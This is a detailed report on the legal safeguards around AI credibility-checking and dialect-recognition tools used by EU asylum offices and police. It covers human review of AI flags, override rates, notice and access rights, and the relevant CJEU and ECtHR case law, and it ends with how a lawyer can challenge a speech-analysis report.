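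The reviewer should ask the person about any point the check flags. "Which calendar did you use?" is a better question than "Why did you change the date?" because the second assumes that the date changed. In a police interview, the question should come after the person has given a free account.

Officers should have to record a reason whether they accept or reject the AI's flag. If only rejections need a reason, a busy officer will accept the flag. The reason should be specific enough for a colleague or a court to check, such as "The recording confirms both dates, and the applicant could not explain the difference", rather than just "flag confirmed".

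For tools that check statements and documents, authorities could reserve review by a second officer for cases where a flag may lead to an arrest, detention or a refusal of protection. The second officer should begin without knowing the first officer's conclusion. The AI Act requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a person by their face in camera footage. EU or national lawmakers can waive that requirement for police and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate.

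Authorities can save staff time by having the program and one officer assess a case separately and calling in a second officer only when their conclusions differ. This keeps the two assessments independent. But if both relied on the same faulty transcript, their conclusions would match and nobody would look again, so the most serious cases need a second officer even when the conclusions match.

To learn whether a flag is useful, an office has to review unflagged accounts as well as flagged ones. Suppose officers, without knowing which accounts were flagged, find an unexplained contradiction in 40% of the flagged accounts and 38% of a random sample of unflagged ones. The flag has then added almost nothing. Checks on a random sample of outputs, like those the Home Office made on its summaries, can show this only if the sample includes people the program did not flag.

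### What review does to 180 flags

The hypothetical program from the beginning of this report checks 1,000 statements, of which 100 are false, and produces 180 flags, half of them wrong. Suppose officers who follow the procedure reject 60% of the wrong flags and 10% of the right ones. These percentages are invented, and no experiment described here shows that officers reject flags at these rates.

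| | Right flags | Wrong flags | All flags | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 90 | 90 | 180 | 50% |
| Rejected by officers | 9 | 54 | 63 | 86% |
| After review | 81 | 36 | 117 | 31% |

Review clears 54 truthful people who were wrongly flagged, which is a large benefit. But nearly a third of the flags that remain are wrong, and an officer has now confirmed them. A judge or prosecutor who reads "confirmed after human review" may give these flags more weight than unreviewed ones.

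The 36 people who remain wrongly flagged after review are unlikely to be a random selection. Officers can most easily clear someone who has a receipt for a used phone or a relative who can confirm a date, so people without such evidence are more likely to stay flagged.

Officers' review also means that more false statements go undetected. The program missed 10 of the 100 false statements, and officers wrongly reject nine correct flags, which brings the total to 19.

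If only 2% of the statements are false, the program produces 18 correct flags and 98 wrong ones. With the same quality of review, officers would confirm about 16 of the correct flags and 39 of the wrong ones, so around 70% of the confirmed flags would still be wrong. Careful review therefore cannot fully make up for a weak program when most people tell the truth.

A second officer who worked independently and as accurately as the first would cut the 36 wrong flags in the first example to about 14, but also the 81 right ones to about 73. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because the first officer would already have caught the easy mistakes.

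### Time, targets and override rates

If each review takes 30 minutes, 180 flags need 90 hours of work, or an hour and 40 minutes for every wrong flag removed. That is a small burden compared with an appeal or a wrongful detention. But if managers set caseload targets assuming that a flag takes five minutes, officers get only 15 hours for the same work. They will skip the recording, because it takes the longest and the file won't show that they didn't open it. When an authority calculates how much time a tool saves, it should subtract the time needed to review the tool's output properly.

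Many organisations will want to measure whether review is meaningful by the override rate, the share of outputs that officers reject. This rate is useful as a warning. A rate near zero is alarming if tests show that half of the flags are wrong, but would be fine if the check is almost always right.

A higher override rate proves much less. In the first example above, officers reject 63 of 180 flags, or 35%. Officers who rejected 35% at random would have the same override rate, but half of the remaining flags would still be wrong. The rate also depends on the cases. If only 2% of statements were false, equally good officers would reject about 52% of flags. An override target would make things worse, because officers could meet it by rejecting the flags that were quickest to reject.

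It would be better to measure whether officers reject the right flags. In training exercises, an office can use test cases with known answers, such as recordings of people whose origin it has reliably established, and attach wrong flags to some of them. An officer who normally catches 60% of wrong flags will usually catch between 8 and 16 out of 20. That range is too wide to rank individual officers, but results from a whole office would show whether its review works, and whether it still works after a software update or an increase in the caseload target.

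## What the person questioned can see, answer and challenge

People who are told about a mistaken flag can often explain it immediately. The law gives them several chances to answer, but most of the rules concern their statements and files, and few require an officer to tell them that a program was involved.

### Before the interview

Regulation (EU) 2024/1348 requires an EU asylum office, when it registers an application, to explain the procedure and the applicant's rights and duties in a language the applicant can be expected to understand. The list of things the office must explain does not include software. But if the office wants to search a phone, it must give its reasons and record them in the file.

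The state pays for an interpreter if the applicant needs one. The applicant can also get free legal counselling, but one counsellor may serve several applicants at once, and no state has to pay for a lawyer at the interview. ECRE (2024), a European network of refugee organisations, notes that the regulation does not define legal counselling and proposes a definition that includes help preparing for the interview. Such help is important here because few applicants would think to ask whether a program has analysed their voice.

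Suspects have stronger rights before questioning. Directive 2012/13/EU requires the police to tell them promptly about the accusation and their rights to silence, a lawyer and an interpreter. Under Directive 2013/48/EU, they can speak to a lawyer in private before the police question them, and the lawyer can take part in the questioning. Witnesses and complainants get these rights only if they become suspects.

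The police do not have to show the suspect all their evidence before the interview. Article 7 of Directive 2012/13/EU lets them wait until the case goes to court, except for documents essential for challenging an arrest or detention. If an AI flag helped to justify the arrest, the lawyer can ask for it immediately.

From December 2027, Article 26 of the AI Act will require authorities to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them. For law enforcement, it refers to Article 13 of the police data protection directive, which lets the police publish the basic information in general form, for example on a website. National law can also let them delay or omit further details to protect an investigation. A suspect may therefore never receive an individual notice. Article 26 requires no notice for tools outside the high-risk class, such as a neutral summariser.

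Since August 2026, authorities that use emotion recognition have had to inform the people exposed to it, so an asylum office could not lawfully use a camera-based lie detector in secret. This duty does not cover systems that the law permits for detecting or investigating crime.

### Answering a flag in the interview

Article 12 of the asylum procedure regulation gives applicants the opportunity to explain "any inconsistencies or contradictions" in their statements. This clearly covers a conflict between statements made in two interviews. It is less clear whether it covers a conflict between a statement and a percentage produced by dialect recognition software, because only the statement came from the applicant.

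The German asylum office's instructions fill this gap for its speech analysis program, DIAS. Elsewhere, an applicant can rely on the general principle of EU law that an authority must hear people before it takes a decision against them. That right is of little use unless the office describes the program's output. An applicant who is told that "a program rated your speech as 60% Iraqi" can respond with an explanation about the dialect of Deir ez-Zor, rather than just denying a general statement that "there are doubts about your origin".

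A suspect can refuse to answer and let the lawyer ask what the program compared. Silence avoids the mistakes people make when they respond to a surprising accusation. But it can also hurt an innocent suspect, whose explanation may depend on camera footage that a shop will delete within days.

### The recording and the transcript

For applications lodged since 12 June 2026, asylum offices must audio-record every personal interview and keep the recording in the applicant's file. The EUAA's non-binding *Practical Guide on the Audio Recording of Personal Interviews* (2025) explains that applicants cannot opt out and advises offices not to hold an interview they cannot record.

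If there is doubt about what the applicant said, the recording prevails over the transcript. It also contains the applicant's own words, whereas the transcript normally contains only the interpreter's version. In the case of the Ethiopian woman whose brother's arrest appeared under two different years, the recordings would show that she said "2013" both times.

The duty does not cover registration and screening interviews. If a program compares a recorded interview with something the applicant supposedly said at registration, she may have no way to prove that the earlier record is wrong.

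The office must tell the applicant the entire content of the transcript, with an interpreter if necessary, and let her correct mistranslations, misunderstandings and factual mistakes before the decision. It then asks her to confirm that the transcript is correct. If she refuses, the office records her reasons but can still decide the case.

There is an exception if national law lets the appeal court use the recording or its transcript as evidence. According to the EUAA, the exception covers a transcript produced during the interview but not one made afterwards from the audio file. An applicant's right to correct a machine transcript can therefore depend on whether the software produced it during the interview. The exception is hard to defend, because an error that the applicant could have corrected in five minutes may lead to a refusal that she then has to appeal.

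The applicant and her lawyer can see the transcript before the decision, but the regulation guarantees access to the recording only on appeal. It gives no right to comment on a summary that a caseworker generates from the transcript. An applicant could therefore approve an accurate transcript and still be refused asylum because the summary left out her uncle's arrest.

Asylum offices must keep the recording for ten years after the final decision, unless the person becomes an EU citizen before then. The AI Act's minimum for keeping a high-risk system's logs is only six months.

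### Credibility tests that EU law forbids

Two CJEU judgments limit how asylum offices may test an account. Both concern men who said they feared persecution because they were gay.

*A, B and C* (2014) concerned three such men whom the Dutch authorities had disbelieved. The court barred detailed questions about sexual practices and questions based only on stereotypes, according to FRA's *CJEU* (2014), a case summary by the EU's fundamental rights agency. It also barred authorities from accepting films of sexual acts or "tests" of homosexuality, even though some of the men had offered such evidence themselves. The court considered this evidence an affront to human dignity and doubted that it proved anything. It also feared that accepting it from one applicant would in effect lead authorities to expect it from others.

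That last concern applies equally to a voluntary lie detector. If passing the test helped some applicants, caseworkers would soon wonder why others had declined it.

The court also held that an office may not disbelieve a man merely because he did not mention his sexual orientation at the first opportunity. A program that compares interviews would flag this kind of omission, and the caseworker may still ask about it.

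*F* (2018) concerned a Nigerian man who applied for asylum in Hungary. The authorities found no fundamental contradictions in his statements but rejected his claim because of a report by a psychologist, who could not confirm that he was gay. The psychologist had used inkblots, a set of portrait photographs and a drawing of a person in the rain.

The CJEU allowed asylum offices and courts to use expert reports in general, but not to base a decision solely on a report or treat its conclusions as binding. It held that psychological tests of this kind were a disproportionate intrusion into private life. The man's consent did not change that, because an applicant who refuses a test has reason to fear the consequences. The court added that such a report is suitable only if its methods are sufficiently reliable by international scientific standards. The court's press release, *An asylum seeker may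 not be subjected to a psychological test* (2018), describes the reliability of the Hungarian report as limited at best.

The ban on relying solely on an expert's report should also apply to a program's output, even though a program is not an expert. The court derived the ban from the authority's duty to assess each application individually, and that duty applies wherever the evidence comes from. A caseworker who can reject a psychologist's opinion should also be able to reject a percentage produced by a program. However, the ban is easy to satisfy on paper, since a refusal can always mention a second reason.

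The requirement that methods be reliable is more useful to an applicant. A lie detector that reads faces would probably fail it, and would also intrude on the private life of an applicant who could hardly refuse the test. The case against DIAS is weaker, because describing a picture for two minutes is far less intimate than a personality test, and dialects do differ between regions. But an applicant can still ask how the German asylum office knows that DIAS is reliable for people from his area, particularly as the office has not published its external evaluation.

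The judgment helps an applicant least against software that compares interviews, because the applicant has already given those statements and comparing them reveals little more about private life. The CJEU also stressed how intimate sexual orientation is, and said that a psychological report with another purpose would be less intrusive. The two judgments therefore do not amount to a general ban on credibility software.

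### Digital evidence that the defence cannot examine

In *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of a teacher whom a Turkish court had sentenced to more than six years in prison for belonging to an armed terrorist organisation. The decisive evidence was data said to show that he had used ByLock, an encrypted messaging app. Turkey's intelligence service had obtained the data from the app's server.

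This evidence could be seriously wrong. In 2017, Turkish prosecutors acknowledged that more than 11,000 phone numbers had connected to ByLock's servers without their users' knowledge. The teacher asked for independent experts to examine the raw data, but the courts neither gave him the data nor properly answered his request.

The European Court found the trial unfair. It did not object to electronic evidence as such, and it accepted that there can be good reasons to withhold raw data. But when the defence cannot have the data, the courts must make up for the disadvantage by explaining why, responding to requests for an independent examination, and addressing serious arguments about reliability. The European Court also found that the Turkish judges had treated use of the app as nearly automatic proof of the offence, without properly establishing what the teacher knew and intended.

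The same reasoning should apply if a conviction rests decisively on a match or score from police software. A prosecutor could not simply present the result and say that the system is accurate. If the software only suggested where to look, and the police then found a payment record, the judgment is less useful to the defence, which can examine the record itself.

*A Typology of Automated Law Enforcement Systems Under EU Law* lists further requirements from the European Court's case law. Withholding the technical details behind an expert report can put the defence at an unfair disadvantage. Material about the reliability of evidence counts as relevant to the defence, and prosecutors may not decide alone what is relevant. When police search a large collection of electronic data, the defence should have a say in the search criteria, and refusing to let it run further searches can raise a fairness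 problem. The man whose sister's message ranked 35th in the police search could use this last point to ask for a new search of the 10,000 messages.

These fair trial rules do not help an asylum applicant directly, because the European Court does not apply them to decisions on entry, residence or removal. An applicant in the EU has to rely on Article 47 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which guarantees an effective remedy before a court.

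### The right to learn how a score came about

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit check had rated her a poor risk. When she asked the credit agency about this, it gave her a score that suggested her credit was very good. It also said it had weighted certain data about her equally, but would not explain more because its method was a trade secret.

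In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of an automated decision about them. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles actually used, so that the person can understand which of their data the system used and how. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The organisation must give this explanation even if the system is complex.

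The court suggested that it may be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. An asylum office with a comparison program might tell an applicant, "The program flagged your account because the two records give different years. It would not have flagged it if the years had matched." The applicant could then focus on explaining the dates, for instance if the records used different calendars.

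This right covers only decisions that count as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. After the SCHUFA judgment on credit scores, that probably includes cases in which caseworkers almost always follow a program's result. If they actually weigh the result, the applicant still has the ordinary right to a copy of her personal data. That includes data the authority generated about her, such as her score, but not necessarily an explanation of the score.

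The police directive also gives people access to their data, but its list of what the police must disclose does not include the logic of an automated decision. A suspect who wants to know how a program works therefore has a better chance through the right to a fair trial than through data protection law.

Correcting a score is harder than seeing it. If a man asks the office to correct "60% Iraqi", the office can reply that the report accurately records what the program calculated. He should therefore also use his right under Article 16 of the GDPR to complete the data with his own statement, so that anyone who opens the report reads about the dialect of his region too.

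### Article 86 before December 2027

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation even if a human made the decision. It applies when an authority bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal effects or affects the person about as seriously. The person must also believe that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

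Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the 2026 amendment postponed the chapter on high-risk systems but not the chapter that contains this article. In practice it has little or no force before 2 December 2027. The right depends on the output of a "high-risk AI system", and the rule that classifies the Annex III systems as high-risk applies only from that date. A lawyer could argue that it is enough for the systems to be listed in Annex III, as they already are. There is no harm in adding that argument to a request, but it would be unwise to depend on it.

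Some applicants may have to wait longer, because the transition rule for older systems delays all of the Act's obligations. An office that uses an unchanged version of a program like DIAS could therefore argue that Article 86 does not bind it until August 2030. The right also does not cover summarising tools that a provider has exempted from the high-risk class. EU or national law can restrict it further, most likely in police work.

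Even when Article 86 applies fully, it will not entitle anyone to be told an error rate. An authority could truthfully explain that a dialect report was one of four reasons for a refusal without saying how often such reports are wrong.

### Trade secrets and police secrecy

The Austrian credit agency's defence failed in part because an organisation cannot decide for itself that a trade secret outweighs a person's right to an explanation. The CJEU held that the organisation must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. National law may not exclude access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake.

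In asylum cases, the applicant's lawyer can see the information in the file on which the decision is based. Article 18 of Regulation (EU) 2024/1348 allows exceptions, for instance for national security, the safety of sources, classified material and the authority's investigative interests, but it does not list trade secrets. If the authority withholds information, it must still make it available to the appeal court and protect the applicant's right of defence. The applicant's lawyer must also receive the relevant material if they have passed a security check.

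The larger problem is that the file may contain only the result of the AI check. Error rates and test reports usually stay with the vendor or another department, so even full access to the file would not reveal them.

Secrecy is hardest to overcome when the result comes from an intelligence service. In *GM* (2022), Hungary had withdrawn a Syrian man's refugee status because security agencies had said, without giving reasons, that he was a danger. The CJEU held that he or his lawyer must learn at least the substance of the grounds, and that the asylum authority may not simply adopt an unexplained opinion. By the same logic, an asylum office could not refuse a man only because an intelligence service had reported that he was "probably not Syrian".

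Police can refuse access to evidence if disclosure would seriously endanger someone's life or fundamental rights, or if refusal is strictly necessary to protect an important public interest such as an ongoing investigation. A court must make that decision or be able to review it. If the police refuse a request under data protection law, the person can ask the data protection authority to check the processing and challenge the authority's conclusion in court.

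Some of this secrecy is reasonable, for instance about how a forgery detector works. But publishing an error rate for eastern Syrians would not help anyone imitate their speech, and a version number is of no use to someone trying to cheat. Authorities should therefore have to justify secrecy for each item they withhold rather than for the program as a whole.

### Appeals and exclusion of evidence

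An asylum refusal must state its reasons in fact and in law. The appeal court must fully examine both the facts and the law as they stand when it decides, so it can consider a linguist's report that did not exist at the time of the refusal.

Collado Lopez argues in a paper on AI in asylum decisions that a right of appeal is not enough if the applicant cannot find out how a system works. That is right, but one of the paper's examples is poor because it treats digital evidence as decisive in the German case about the Afghan woman's phone. The court found no sign that the office had used the phone data to resolve any doubt.

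Lack of money can be an equally serious obstacle. Free legal assistance is available on appeal, but states may refuse it if the appeal has no tangible prospect of success. ECRE criticises this test, which is a particular problem for someone who needs a lawyer and an expert to show that a program was wrong, because the appeal may look hopeless without them.

In criminal cases, no general EU rule excludes evidence from an unreliable program. If the police breached the right to silence or to a lawyer, the directives require courts to respect the rights of the defence and the fairness of the trial when they assess the resulting statement, but leave the rules on admissibility to national law.

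The CJEU went further in *M.N.* (2024), a case about messages that French police had collected from the encrypted phone service EncroChat. It held that criminal courts must disregard such evidence if the defendant cannot comment on it effectively and it is likely to have a preponderant influence on the findings of fact. The judgment concerns evidence that one EU state obtains from another, but its reasoning would apply equally to a secret AI score.

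Excluding a flag at trial does not exclude a confession that it led to, so the defence has to challenge the confession separately.

### A challenge to a speech report

Suppose DIAS rates the speech of the man from Deir ez-Zor as 52% Iraqi and 44% Levantine, and the caseworker now doubts that he is Syrian. His lawyer should ask for the six things in the table, which gives the best legal basis for each and the equivalent for a suspect flagged by police software.

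| Request | Asylum applicant | Suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Original input | GDPR, Article 15; Article 18 of the procedure regulation if it is in the file | Directive 2012/13/EU, Article 7 |
| Software version | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h), if the result in effect decided the case; otherwise Charter, Article 47 | Right to a fair trial |
| Error rate for this group | *F*, on reliable methods; Charter, Article 47 | Right to a fair trial |
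| Cut-off | Same as for the software version | Right to a fair trial |
| Log | GDPR, Article 15, for when and why staff consulted the data | Police data protection directive, Article 25, with Directive 2012/13/EU, Article 7 |
| Reviewer's reasons | Article 36 of the procedure regulation, for a refusal; later also AI Act, Article 86 | Directive 2012/13/EU, Article 6, for an arrest; right to a fair trial, for a conviction |

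Requests for the input and for the reasons for a refusal have the firmest basis. Requests for the tool's version, error rate and cut-off depend more on argument, and a court may have to order the office to answer them.

**The input** is the two-minute recording. A linguist can listen to it for background noise, a switch to Standard Arabic, or words that people use in eastern Syria but not in Iraq. The lawyer should ask the office to preserve the recording at once, because the ten-year storage rule for interviews does not clearly cover it.

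**The version** shows which dialects the program could recognise that day, and whether anyone had tested it since the last update.

**The error rate** has to be for people from his region. If the program wrongly contradicts 15% of true claims and detects 85% of false ones, a contradiction multiplies the odds that a claim is false by about 5.7. If it wrongly contradicts 50% of true claims from eastern Syrians and still detects 85% of false ones, a contradiction multiplies those odds by only 1.7.

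The cut-off matters because 52% and 44% are so close. The office should explain why it counts this result against him instead of treating it as unclear.

**The log** can show whether the caseworker played the recording. The EUAA recommends that offices log who opens an interview's audio file, when and why, and the same practice would make sense here. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the CJEU held that people can learn when and for what purpose staff consulted their data, but normally not which employees did.

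**The reviewer's reasons** should include why the caseworker accepted the result despite the man's explanation. The lawyer may not get every internal note. In *YS and Others* (2014), the CJEU held that applicants for residence permits can obtain the personal data in a caseworker's memo, but not the legal analysis itself.

The lawyer should send these requests as soon as the caseworker mentions the report. Under the GDPR, an authority has one month to answer a request and can extend this by two months, while the deadline for an appeal may be as short as five days. If the refusal arrives before the answer, the lawyer should appeal in time, ask the court to order the office to produce the missing items, and commission a linguist without waiting for them. If the office still cannot say how often DIAS is wrong about people from eastern Syria, the lawyer can argue that the court has no basis for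 giving the 52% any weight.
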